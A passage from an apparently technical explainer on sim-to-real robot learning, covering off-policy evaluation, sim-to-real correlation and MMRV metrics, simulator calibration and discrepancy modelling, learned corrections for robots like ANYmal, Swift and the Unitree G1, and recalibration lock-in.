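Training in this simulator will favour k = 1, which reaches the target in a single step. On the real robot, the policy observes no movement after its first command, so it sends the same command again. The gripper reaches the target at step 2 and overshoots by 10 mm at step 3. The correction also arrives late, so the gripper keeps swinging between 10 mm on either side of the target indefinitely. The replay error was small because the recorded commands were gentle, so it did not show how the delay would affect a policy that reacted strongly.

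A large replay error can be harmless if the policy keeps checking the puck's position, because it may then correct the small disturbances that make two open-loop paths drift apart.

*Physical AI* adds that recordings used to fit a simulator can't also show that the fit is accurate, so engineers need to set some recordings aside to test it. Even these may not reveal a fault if they come from the policy now in use, as the next section explains.

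### Estimating a policy's value from logs

Replay tests the simulator's predictions of movement. *Off-policy evaluation* uses logs to estimate the value of a policy that has never run in the real world, which matters more to an engineer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares three ways of making this estimate.

Suppose a shop has offered a discount to a random 20% of its customers and wants to know what would happen if it offered the discount to everyone. *Importance sampling* uses only the customers who received the discount and counts each of them five times, since each stands for five customers. More generally, each record gets a weight

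ρ = probability of the recorded action under the new policy / its probability under the old one

A second method asks a model, such as a simulator, what each customer would do under the new policy. A third, called *doubly robust*, combines the two. For a single decision, the estimates are

importance sampling = average of ρ · y

model = average of f(x, new action)

doubly robust = model estimate + average of ρ · ( y − f(x, a) )

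where x is what the shop knows about the customer, a the recorded action, y the real outcome and f the model's prediction. The last term estimates how much the model underrates or overrates this particular policy. In the notation used earlier it is an estimate of −E(π), obtained without running π.

Rawat tested the methods on artificial data in which an action helped some people more than others. One model included this difference, while a second, misspecified model assumed the action helped everyone equally. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error over 20 logs of 1,000 records each. The true value of the new policy, calculated from the equations that generated the data, is about 2.28.

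| Method | Correct model | Misspecified model |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Model alone | 0.056 | 0.093 |
| Doubly robust | 0.065 | 0.076 |

The misspecified model underestimated the policy's value by an average of 0.072, and larger logs didn't reduce the error. The correction in the doubly robust method reduced this bias to 0.002. When the model was correct, the correction only added noise, and the model alone gave the best estimates. The doubly robust estimate also varied by about 0.078 between logs, as much as the bias it removed, so one log of this size might not reveal the simulator's error.

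Rawat's test gave the methods the exact probabilities of the old policy's actions. Real logs often lack these probabilities, and sometimes they also lack the reason for an action. If shop assistants tend to offer discounts to customers who seem about to leave, and nobody records that impression, the discount will look less effective than it is. The log must also contain the actions that the new policy would take. If it contains no hard strikes, for example, weighting cannot recover their value.

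Off-policy evaluation is difficult for long tasks, even with perfect records. If the old policy chose the new policy's action with probability 0.8 at each step, only about one 50-step episode in 70,000 would match the new policy throughout. Off-policy evaluation therefore suits pricing and recommendations better than walking robots.

### Comparing rankings with real trials

Once an engineer has tested several policies in both the simulator and reality, there are two common ways to summarise the agreement. The *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, which Kadian and colleagues introduced, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. If S_i is the score of policy i in the simulator, R_i its score in reality, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages, then

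correlation = Σ (S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √( Σ (S_i − S̄)² · Σ (R_i − R̄)² )

The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, comes from Li and colleagues. It measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are:

violation(i, j) = | R_i − R_j | if the simulator ranks i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = average, over all policies i, of the largest violation(i, j)

An invented example with five policies shows how the two differ.

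| Policy | Success in the simulator | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 30% |
| E | 30% | 20% |

The simulated average is 60% and the real average is 50%. The products of each policy's two deviations from these averages sum to 0.25, and the squared deviations sum to 0.26 in both simulation and reality, so the correlation is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. The simulator's only ranking mistake is to put B above A, although A does 10 percentage points better in reality. The largest violation is therefore 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for the rest, and averaging over the five policies gives an MMRV of 0.04. Neither measure reflects the 10 points by which the simulator overrates the policies on average.

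The correlation depends heavily on which policies the engineer includes. Among A, B and C alone it drops to 0.79, and between A and B it is −1. Adding a few very poor policies to the test usually raises the correlation. Li and colleagues proposed the MMRV partly for this reason, and partly because a simulator can rank every policy correctly even if the scores don't lie on a straight line.

In tests of six policies on three groups of tasks with a Google robot, SIMPLER's average correlation with reality was 0.924 and its average MMRV, where lower is better, was 0.056. An easier method, which compares a policy's actions with those in recorded demonstrations, did worse, at 0.308 and 0.375. Rankings were also better when the replay error was lower. On the task of picking up a drink can, three settings of the simulated arm's controller had replay errors of 0.131, 0.267 and 0.432 (on a scale that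 adds position and rotation errors). Their MMRVs rose in the same order, from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100.

A simulator's results can match real ones well on average and still be badly wrong for a particular policy. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that a policy called Open-π₀ did very badly at putting an eggplant in a sink in the SIMPLER simulator but often succeeded on the real robot. The same project also automated real trials by having the robot reset the scene and score the results itself, which cut the time people spent on evaluation by more than 99%.

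### How little a few policies prove

Real trials are scarce, so these correlations often rest on fewer than ten policies. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to transform the correlation r into

z = ½ · ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. For a correlation of 0.6 among nine policies, z is 0.693 and the standard error 0.408. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.107 to 1.493, and converting back gives a correlation anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.90. The simulator might be an excellent guide or no guide at all. With the same correlation, it takes eleven policies just to exclude zero and 56 to push the lower end of the interval up to 0.4. Kadian and colleagues' best setting for Habitat, with a correlation of 0.844 on nine policies, has an interval from 0.41 to 0.97.

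Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats the policies as independent draws from a large population, but researchers often test several versions of the same policy, which tend to succeed and fail together.

The scores are also uncertain. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies run 20 to 40 real trials. A policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. An engineer would need about 290 real trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that policy A in the table is better than B. With 20 trials, the apparent ranking mistake could easily be due to chance.

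### Why one benchmark had a negative correlation

Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, asked whether simulation can help researchers choose the network that processes a robot's camera images. They compared five such networks on tasks including pushing a cube and opening a drawer, with over 110 hours of trials on real robots. Results from CortexBench, an existing set of simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.475 with the real results. The researchers then built simulated versions of their own tasks, used as many demonstrations as they had for the real robot, and tested the final version of each policy instead of the best version from training. The correlation rose to 0.895.

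Both figures combine four tasks, with one point for each network on each task. Some tasks are easy both in the simulator and in reality, which raises the correlation whether or not the simulator ranks the networks well. Subtracting each task's average from the published success rates leaves a correlation of about 0.66 for the matched simulator, which is still useful but much less impressive. The correlation between each network's overall CortexBench score and its average real result on the four tasks is about zero, so the −0.475 doesn't mean that networks with better benchmark scores did worse on robots. Both conclusions are tentative because they rest on only five networks.

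The study also shows that a simulator can be a good guide to which network to use and still produce policies that fail on a real robot. The real scores came from policies trained on real demonstrations, and the simulated scores came from separate policies trained on simulated ones. When Silwal and colleagues moved the simulator-trained policies to the robot, every policy for picking up a bottle failed every time, after succeeding in 70% to 87% of simulated trials. Policies from the simulator transferred well on only one task, navigating to a photographed place, where the best succeeded in nine of ten real trials.

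### Adding simulated trials to real ones

If the simulator's errors are fairly consistent, a few real trials can measure them and thousands of simulated trials can do the rest. Badithela and colleagues built a method called SureSim on this idea. They recreate each real test in the simulator, with the same object in the same place, and calculate

estimate = average simulated score over many scenes + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes

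Suppose a policy succeeds in 72% of 700 simulated scenes, and in 60 paired scenes, which are run both in simulation and in reality, the real success rate is 10 points below the simulated one. Subtracting that gap from 72% gives an estimated real success rate of 62%. This estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is, as long as the paired and unpaired scenes come from the same population.

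The simulator's quality affects only the estimate's precision. If real and simulated scores vary equally and simulated trials are unlimited, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance from real trials alone, where ρ is now the correlation between real and simulated scores across scenes. So the method helps only if ρ is above 0.5. The table compares that rule with three of the paper's experiments, in which a robot arm picked up toy food and other small objects.

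| Policy tested | Correlation across scenes | Variance ratio from the rule | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to pick up a tomato | 0.72 | 0.56 | Over 25% |
| General policy π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.82 | Over 20% |
| General policy π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 2.10 | None |

In the first experiment, the interval for the policy's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The rule predicts a larger reduction, but SureSim's intervals are designed to hold for small samples without assumptions about the shape of the data, which makes them wider. Adding simulated trials eventually stops helping, because the 60 paired trials limit how precisely the simulator's bias can be estimated.

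The last two experiments used the same policy and simulator, but only one included a fourth starting position, which was hard both in simulation and in reality. Without it, the simulator couldn't predict the smaller differences among the other three, just as the correlation in the invented table fell when the weak policies were left out.

The guarantee is also less certain to hold in these experiments than in theory. The paired scenes used about 120 objects the researchers owned, while the additional simulated scenes used more than 2,000 objects from online collections. The researchers removed objects with no real counterpart, but if the online objects were easier to grasp on average, the estimate would be too high and the interval wouldn't account for that bias.

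An older technique, *control variates*, multiplies the simulator's contribution by a coefficient that shrinks when the simulator is uninformative. With n paired and k additional simulated trials, the best coefficient reduces the estimate's variance by a fraction ρ² · k/(n + k), where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied this to a four-legged robot, with 200 paired runs and 400 additional simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real errors in walking speed was only 0.073, so the formula predicts a reduction of about 0.35%, which matches the measured result. The researchers then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed.

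Control variates can't make an estimate worse if you know the best coefficient, but in practice you have to estimate it from the same few trials. When Badithela and colleagues used one simulator in place of reality so that they could check the answers, control-variate intervals sometimes contained the true value less often as they added simulated trials.

Two papers from 2026 extend both methods. *Beyond Binary Success* uses SureSim's two-part estimate with scenes reconstructed from real images, and allocates about 90% of the permitted risk of error to the paired trials, where data are scarcest. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* applies control variates during training. It starts the simulator from states the real robot has visited, and uses the difference between simulated and real outcomes to correct the agent's value estimates.

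Each of these intervals applies to one policy, chosen in advance. If an engineer calculates independent 95% intervals for ten policies, there is a 40% chance that at least one misses the true value. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate then brings back the optimizer's curse.

### After more training

None of these comparisons can show that the simulator will correctly predict how the next policy performs in reality. Suppose the engineer with the five invented policies is satisfied with a correlation of 0.96 and trains a sixth for much longer in the same simulator. It succeeds in 100% of simulated trials but only 10% of real ones, because it exploits a simulator fault that the first five never triggered. With this policy included, the correlation is 0.30 and the MMRV is 0.45.

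The earlier figure was correct for the five policies it described. Their simulated scores were high mostly because the policies were good, but longer training weakens the link between score and quality. The policies in Li and colleagues' study had learned from real data, so they had no chance to exploit SIMPLER. The strong correlation in that study supports using SIMPLER to test such policies, but it is little evidence about policies trained in SIMPLER.

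*Physical AI* therefore advises repeating the comparison whenever the policies or conditions change. For a policy still in training, that means running real trials at several points during training. If the simulated score keeps rising after the real one has stopped rising, the policy has probably begun to exploit the simulator. An engineer who uses those trials to decide when to stop training will need new trials to measure the final policy, because its score in the original ones may be partly due to luck.

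## How can a simulator be corrected, and how much detail is enough?

The recordings used to find a simulator's errors can also help correct them. Engineers usually start with calibration, which means setting the simulator's adjustable numbers so that its output matches real measurements. Calibration works well for parametric errors but can hide structural ones, as in the earlier example of a puck on a film of air.

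### Calibration step by step

Bjelonic and colleagues calibrate a legged robot such as ANYmal as follows:

1. Fix the robot's body to a stand, with its legs in the air, and record how the joints move in response to a series of commands.
2. Start 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with a different guess at the parameters.
3. Send the recorded commands to every copy and calculate the replay error in its joint positions.
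4. Generate new guesses from the best ones and repeat.

A robot with 12 joints has 49 parameters: an inertia, two kinds of friction and a position offset for each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot.

This search returns a single best set of numbers. *Physical AI* describes a Bayesian version that returns a range of plausible ones:

probability of the parameters given the data ∝ probability of the data given the parameters × prior probability of the parameters

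The prior holds what the engineer already knows from datasheets and physical limits.

The recordings must contain movements that depend on every parameter being fitted. For one robot arm, *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) combines holding still, moving between two points and swinging back and forth, because each depends on different parameters. Some parameters are still hard to separate, because a heavy arm with a strong motor can accelerate exactly like a light arm with a weak one. Recordings of free movement may therefore determine only the ratio of strength to weight. *X2Real* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting only the simulated arm's control settings. It also divides its recordings into three sets, for finding candidate settings, choosing among them and measuring the final error.

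In *SimVLA* (2026), calibration reduced the average error in the position of a robot's hands from 83.4 to 13.3 mm. Matching joint angles, hand positions or both gave similar results, so calibrating mattered more than the choice of what to match. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) also tested the trained policies on a real robot. The policy trained with default motor settings turned 109 degrees off course on average, while the one trained with calibrated settings turned 27 degrees.

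### A parameter that absorbs a structural error

Suppose a puck slows down at a rate of 1 + 0.2v² metres per second squared, where v is its speed in metres per second. The 1 comes from friction and the 0.2v² from air drag. The simulator has no drag, so it allows only a constant deceleration a. The stopping distances are then

real distance = 2.5 · ln(1 + 0.2v²)

simulated distance = v² / (2a)

An engineer strikes the real puck at 1 metre a second and it stops after 0.456 m. Setting a to 1.10 reproduces this distance, but the simulator's predictions are wrong at any higher speed.

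| Strike speed | Real distance | Simulated distance with a = 1.10 | Value of a that would fit this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.46 m | 0.46 m | 1.10 |
| 2 m/s | 1.47 m | 1.82 m | 1.36 |
| 3 m/s | 2.57 m | 4.10 m | 1.75 |
| 4 m/s | 3.59 m | 7.29 m | 2.23 |
| 5 m/s | 4.48 m | 11.4 m | 2.79 |

The fitted constant includes the drag at 1 metre a second, so it is too high for friction alone and far too low for fast glides. A policy trained in this simulator to send the puck 4.5 metres would strike it at 3.1 metres a second, but the real puck would stop after 2.7 metres.

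Taking more measurements at the same speed makes the engineer more confident in the wrong value. If each measurement has a random error of about 1 cm, a hundred glides determine the constant to within about 0.002, but the result is still 0.1 away from the true friction. Including fast glides in the fit doesn't solve the problem either. The constant that best fits the distances at 1 and 5 metres a second together is 2.78, which is nearly perfect for the fast glide but predicts 18 cm instead of 46 cm for the slow one.

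The last column of the table is a useful warning, because if a supposed constant changes with the speed of the test, the equations are wrong. *Physical AI* therefore recommends testing at speeds, loads and contact points outside the fitting data, which can expose structural errors such as leaving out a twisting cable or a soft gripper pad.

### An explicit term for the model's error

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed treating the model's error as an unknown to estimate along with the parameters. For the puck, that gives

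measured distance = v² / (2a) + δ(v) + measurement noise

where δ(v) is the *discrepancy*, the part of the distance that the simulator gets wrong even with the right friction. Statisticians often model it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that here assumes similar discrepancies at similar speeds. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding such a term when the errors left after calibration form a smooth pattern. The puck's errors do, because they grow steadily with speed, while measurement noise would scatter on both sides of zero.

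A basic weakness of the method, stated in *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), is that the model is unidentifiable, meaning that the data can't separate the parameter from the discrepancy. At 1 metre a second, a friction value of 1.00 with a discrepancy of −4.4 cm gives the same distance as 1.10 with no discrepancy, or 1.30 with +7.1 cm. Testing more speeds doesn't solve this, because a different curve for δ can always compensate for a different value of a.

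Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 how prior knowledge about the discrepancy can narrow the possibilities. Drag can only shorten a glide, so δ can't be positive, which rules out any friction value above 1.10. Drag also fades faster than friction as the puck slows. A strike at 0.3 metres a second therefore gives a friction value of 1.01, close to the truth, but the puck travels only 4.5 cm, so the engineer has to measure the distance precisely.

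Researchers have tested discrepancy terms on simple models of blood flow in the arteries, by generating data from one model and fitting another that lacks part of it. In *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022), the estimate of the arteries' resistance without a discrepancy term became more biased as the missing part grew. The fit also overestimated the measurement noise, because it treated the structural error as noise. Adding a discrepancy term gave reasonable estimates of both the resistance and the noise. Overestimated noise is also a problem for training, because a controller can come to rely on the excess, as in the early experiments on the reality gap.

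Adding a discrepancy term to a model can make its parameter estimates more uncertain. In *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022), the ranges of plausible values with this term contained the truth for every simulated individual, but some were quite wide. Assuming that all individuals shared the same discrepancy reduced the uncertainty by 34% for one parameter and 47% for the other. A company with many copies of the same robot might be able to do something similar.

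A discrepancy term also can't supply missing data. Far from the speeds in the recordings, a standard Gaussian process returns to its starting assumption of no discrepancy and reports a wide margin of error. If the recordings included only glides at around 1 metre a second, the corrected simulator would still predict about 11 or 12 metres for a strike at 5 metres a second. The engineer could tell from the margin that the prediction was unreliable, but a policy trained on the central prediction would strike just as badly as before.

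### Learned corrections

A training simulator for an agent that acts 25 times a second needs a correction at every step, so a correction to the stopping distance is of little use. Step-by-step recordings also hold more information than stopping distances. A puck struck at 5 metres a second takes 2.6 seconds to stop, so a single glide provides 64 readings at speeds from 5 metres a second down to 0. Engineers can fit a residual model to these readings and attach it to the simulator in several places. In the formulas below, f is the original simulator, s the state, a the action and s′ the next state.

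| What the network changes | Formula | For the puck |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's output | s′ = f(s, a) + g(s, a) | Add the missing drag at each step |
| The simulator's input | s′ = f(s, a + μ(s, a)) | Weaken the strike |
| The motor model | torque = network(recent commands and movements) | Model the arm's real response |
| The parameters | friction = network(s) | Let friction rise with speed |

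Where a correction is applied affects which errors it can fix. Weakening a strike from 5 to 3.1 metres a second makes the simulated puck stop in the right place, but the puck takes 2.9 seconds to get there instead of 2.6. An agent that had to hit a moving target would still learn the wrong timing. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* points out that, for walking robots, a correction to the action changes only as often as the policy acts, while a correction to the motors' torque applies at every step of the physics engine and can therefore represent more.

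According to *World Translation* (2026), correcting a simulator's output and correcting its input both rely on the recent past containing enough information to infer whatever the simulator leaves out. For example, a network that receives only a fiftieth of a second of joint movement probably can't infer whether a motor has been running hot for ten minutes.

Jiang and Tan (2021), in *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, describe SimGAN, which changes the simulator's parameters. A neural network sets the friction and motor strength at each moment according to the robot's state, while the physics equations stay the same. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real movements from simulated ones, and the first network earns a reward when the discriminator classifies simulated movements as real. The engineer doesn't have to define a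 similarity measure or match each simulated run with a real one.

With less than ten minutes of data, SimGAN learned to imitate a soft floor, and policies retrained in the corrected simulator outperformed those from several other methods. The "real" robot in these tests was another simulation, because the researchers had little access to hardware in 2020. The results therefore show that the method can recover the kinds of differences the researchers programmed in.

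### Four minutes of data from a walking robot

The legged robot ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, and an earlier hand-built model of these actuators had nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced that model with a small neural network. The network predicts the torque at a joint from the joint's speed and its distance from the commanded position, now and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds.

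To collect data, the researchers made the robot's feet trace waves at 1 to 25 cycles a second while someone pushed the robot. The 12 identical motors produced over a million samples in less than four minutes. The wide range was necessary because networks trained on a narrower range made the simulated robot oscillate unnaturally.

On recordings held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor that delivers any torque instantly. On recordings of policies trained later, the network's error rose to 0.97 and the ideal model's to 5.74. Training had moved the robot away from the movements in the original data, and the network became less accurate but was still far more accurate than the ideal model.

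A policy trained with the network ran at 1.5 metres a second on the real robot, 25% faster than the robot's previous record, and at 1.58 in the simulator. Policies trained with ideal motors, or with a hand-built model that the team had tuned for more than a week, fell before completing a step.

This method needs torque measurements, which many robots can't provide. *Contact-UAN* (2026) instead corrects a humanoid's joint commands, and trains the correction by comparing simulated joint positions and speeds with recorded ones.

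### Fifty seconds of data from a racing drone

A fast drone needs corrections to its sensing as well as its motion. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built Swift, a drone that races with only its own sensors and computer. Their simulator already modelled the propellers, the air and the sagging battery. But the real drone's estimate of its own position drifts when fast flight blurs the camera images, and some forces were still missing. The researchers corrected both errors in four steps:

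1. They trained a policy in the simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. They flew it around the real track for about 50 seconds. External cameras gave the policy exact positions, while the onboard sensors recorded their own estimates.
3. They compared the estimates with the exact positions to learn the sensing errors, and real with simulated accelerations to learn the missing forces.
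4. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

The corrected simulator estimates the error in its forces by averaging the errors from the five most similar moments in the recordings. The sensing errors were more random, so the researchers used Gaussian processes to generate many plausible patterns of drift.

Swift then raced three human champions around a 75-metre course with seven gates. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its best time was half a second faster than any human's. It lost ten races, eight of them after a collision with a gate or the other drone. Swift reacted within 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, although its camera had a quarter of the frame rate of theirs.

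No uncorrected version of Swift took part in the races, so the evidence that the corrections were necessary comes from simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues made a test world more realistic by adding the measured sensing errors, more accurate aerodynamics or both. Swift completed the course each time. Three rival methods, including a policy trained with randomised physics, couldn't finish a lap in any of these worlds. Swift had an advantage, because the test generated its sensing errors with the same model that Swift had trained on. The rivals did better when given that model too, but Swift was still the only one to finish reliably.

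The corrections apply to one drone on one track. The researchers fitted the aerodynamics to that course, and a change in lighting could make the vision system fail.

### Corrected actions for a humanoid

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained policies in simulation to imitate athletes' movements from videos, ran them and recorded the results. Then they put the simulated robot into each recorded state and replayed the recorded action. They used reinforcement learning to train a network to adjust the action so that the simulated robot moved as the recorded one had, and penalised large adjustments.

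If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the network learns to weaken the commands to the legs. The researchers then froze the network, left it in the simulator and trained the policies further. The final policy runs on the robot without the network, because the real motors are already weaker than the simulated ones.

They first tested this with a second simulator, IsaacSim, in place of the real robot. The table gives the average error in the position of the robot's body parts, in millimetres. The first two columns of figures come from replaying recorded actions, and the last from running retrained policies on the hardest movements.

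| Correction to the training simulator | Replay, 0.25 s | Replay, 1 s | Policy, hard movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 80.8 | 148 |
| Calibrated parameters | 19.4 | 77.6 | 165 |
| Corrected output | 24.4 | 68.1 | 137 |
| Corrected actions (ASAP) | 19.9 | 37.9 | 129 |

ASAP had no advantage when error was measured over a quarter of a second, but it halved the error over a full second. Calibration improved the replays slightly but made the policies worse. The policies trained with a corrected output completed two thirds of the hard movements, while the others completed all of them.

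A correction for all 23 of the physical robot's joints would have needed more than 400 recorded movements, and two robots broke during data collection because the athletic movements overheated their motors. The researchers therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings. This reduced the average error from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a celebration by the basketball player LeBron James that wasn't in the correction's training data. The hardware comparison included only policies with and without ASAP, so it doesn't show whether ordinary calibration would have helped as much.

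An ankle correction can also compensate for an error elsewhere in the simulator, as the puck's friction could. If the simulated hips are too strong, the network can't weaken them, but it can alter the ankles until the simulated movements match the recorded ones. This compensation may then fail in a movement that uses the hips differently. *TAM* (2026) notes that corrections of this kind usually depend on a particular policy, task or way of collecting data, so a new policy may need new recordings.

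### Scenes rebuilt from real data

Engineers can also correct a simulator's scenery by scanning a real place, as Kadian and colleagues did with their laboratory. A scan captures shapes and colours well, but not masses or friction coefficients. These omissions mattered in an object-pushing task described in *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025). A robot trained in RoboGSim, which rebuilds scenes from images, succeeded in 30% of real attempts. The success rate was 75% with a learned model that also built in physical laws and with training on physically varied copies of the scene.

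*RobotArena ∞* (2025) turns recordings of real robots into simulated scenes, then calibrates the simulated arm by adjusting its control settings until it follows the recorded path. It leaves the gripper uncalibrated because the recordings usually show only whether the gripper was told to open or close. Contact errors are likely to do the most damage during gripping.

Simulators built from scans of real buildings also differ from reality. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) used a Spot robot in a university building to test a method for finding household objects. The method had succeeded in 53.9% of searches in simulated scanned homes, but on the robot it succeeded in 30 of 66, or 45.5%. An operator twice had to stop the robot from walking into a glass wall, and its depth camera had a usable range of 3 metres, compared with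 5 in the simulator. The lower success rate can't be confidently attributed to these problems, because chance could produce a difference this large in 66 trials, and the buildings and some of the objects were different too.

### Recalibration and the shop that sells out

Motors wear out and customers change their habits, so a corrected simulator doesn't stay accurate. The usual remedy is to repeat a cycle of deploying the policy, recording what happens, recalibrating the simulator and retraining the policy. In the learned simulator described earlier, this cycle fixed the error that made boxes jump into the robot's hand. But each round's recordings come from the policy in use, so they may not include the data needed to correct the simulator.

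*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a shop that sells out. Suppose the shop calibrated its simulator when customers wanted 20 sandwiches a day, and it orders 20. Demand then rises to 30. The shop's records still show 20 ordered and 20 sold, so recalibrating changes nothing. The simulator keeps predicting that an order of 30 would leave 10 sandwiches unsold, so the shop never orders that many. If demand had fallen to 15 instead, five unsold sandwiches would have revealed the change the next day.

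Parikh and colleagues call this effect *lock-in*. It occurs when the model estimates each action's result separately, so an action nobody takes keeps its old estimate. In one of their examples, an untried action steadily improves, and the loss from ignoring it grows roughly with the square of the time since it became the better choice. Recalibrating more often doesn't help. A model that links the actions, for example through a shared level of demand, can sometimes escape lock-in, because sales at one order size then inform its estimates for other sizes.

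Robots can have the same problem. When Kaufmann and colleagues collected new data with Swift's improved policy and trained it again, almost nothing changed. The simulator may have become accurate enough for that track, or the policy's flights may no longer have included the situations where the simulator was wrong.

Parikh and colleagues compare four strategies on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. The table gives the median gain in profit when unsold stock is expensive and demand rises at many machines without showing up in current sales.

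| Strategy | What the operator does | Gain over keeping the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy | Never recalibrates | – |
| Adapt passively | Recalibrates from the results of the current orders | 51% |
| Explore | May try other orders at any machine on any day | 35% or 50%, depending on the algorithm |
| Experiment | Tries random orders at a sample of machines for a fixed period, within a budget | 72% |

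The budget for an experiment is a limit on simulated losses. Before ordering 30 sandwiches at a few shops, the operator uses the simulator to calculate what the test would cost. If the simulator is still right, the expected real loss is no larger than the budget. If it is wrong, the loss can exceed the budget by an amount that depends on its errors about the tested orders.

The experiment's lead over passive adaptation was largest, at 21%, when demand took about 23 days to shift halfway. Passive adaptation followed such a change too slowly. At most other speeds the lead was 5% or less, and an exploring algorithm did best when the shift was very slow. If demand changed at only a few machines, passive adaptation was enough, gaining 12 to 18% at all but the slowest speed. If unsold stock was cheap, no strategy gained more than about 3%.

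When nothing has changed, no strategy can beat keeping the policy, and looking for a change costs money. When unsold stock was expensive, the experiments cost about 2% of profit in most such cases, while the exploring algorithms lost between 16% and 96%. A bounded experiment therefore makes most sense when mistakes are expensive, a change could affect many machines, and the operator doesn't know whether anything has changed.

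The simulator was less useful for designing the experiment. Choosing tests at random worked as well as choosing those with the highest simulated gain, though the simulator still helped the operator estimate the cost and decide whether to test. The percentages depend on this invented fleet, and the study used no real sales data.

### Does more detail always help?

Corrections usually add detail, which makes a simulator slower. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) asked whether the added detail is worth the lost speed. In their navigation experiment, which Deng and colleagues cite, policies learned to guide a four-legged robot through buildings it had never visited. The detailed simulator calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The crude one had no leg physics and, once a second, moved the whole robot to where its commanded speed would have taken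 it.

On a real Spot robot, policies trained in the crude simulator completed all 15 test runs and came within 20 cm of an obstacle an average of 3.1 times per run. Policies from one detailed simulator completed about 67% of their runs and came that close 12.9 times per run, while those from another completed 40% and came that close 41.2 times. In one comparison, the crude simulator also gave the policy ten times as much practice in less than half the training time.

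The detailed simulators weren't accurate models of Spot, although the paper presents the result as a case for lower fidelity. Boston Dynamics doesn't publish the program that controls the robot's legs, so the researchers simulated a different one, and the policies learned to cope with that controller's faults. Apart from the difference in training, the experiment therefore compares a crude model with a detailed but wrong one. Adding a little measured detail to the crude simulator helped. With random errors fitted to 6,000 measurements of how Spot responds to commands, the policies' average SPL, the measure of path efficiency used earlier, rose from 0.83 to as much as 0.89.

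*Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025) extended the approach to teams of robots. Some realism was essential, such as matching the simulated robots' speed to the real ones', but giving the simulated robots their true size reduced the team's score from 0.90 to 0.20 in one set of tests and from 1.00 to 0.50 in another. The paper's explanation for such effects is that complex simulations can make learning harder without improving transfer.

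These results seem to contradict the ANYmal experiments, where a policy trained with ideal motors couldn't take a step, but the two policies had different jobs. ANYmal's policy commanded each joint, so every error in the simulated motors affected it directly. Truong's policy chose only a speed and direction, and left the legs to a controller that already worked. Truong and colleagues say their approach doesn't suit walking controllers or skilled handling of objects, which need accurate physics.

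For policies that work from camera images, realistic rendering can matter more than realistic physics. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained robot policies on five tasks with different qualities of rendering, and with gravity, friction and bounciness set to extreme values. More realistic images consistently raised success on the real robot. Realistic physics also helped, but less. Physics would probably matter more than rendering in tasks that depend on how far an object slides, as the pushing example suggests.

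*Beyond Imitation* (2026) focuses on matching the task's layout and the arm's movements, which stay within about 2 cm of the real ones, and deliberately leaves textures and lighting unmatched. This mismatch is acceptable because the policy also trains on real demonstrations, which show the real textures and lighting.

### Accuracy that affects value

One way to decide what to leave out is to require the simulator to be right only about what affects value. If the rewards are correct, the simulator's error about a policy π is exactly

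J_sim(π) − J_real(π) = expected sum, over the steps t of a real run, of γᵗ⁺¹ · ( V̄_sim − V̄_real )

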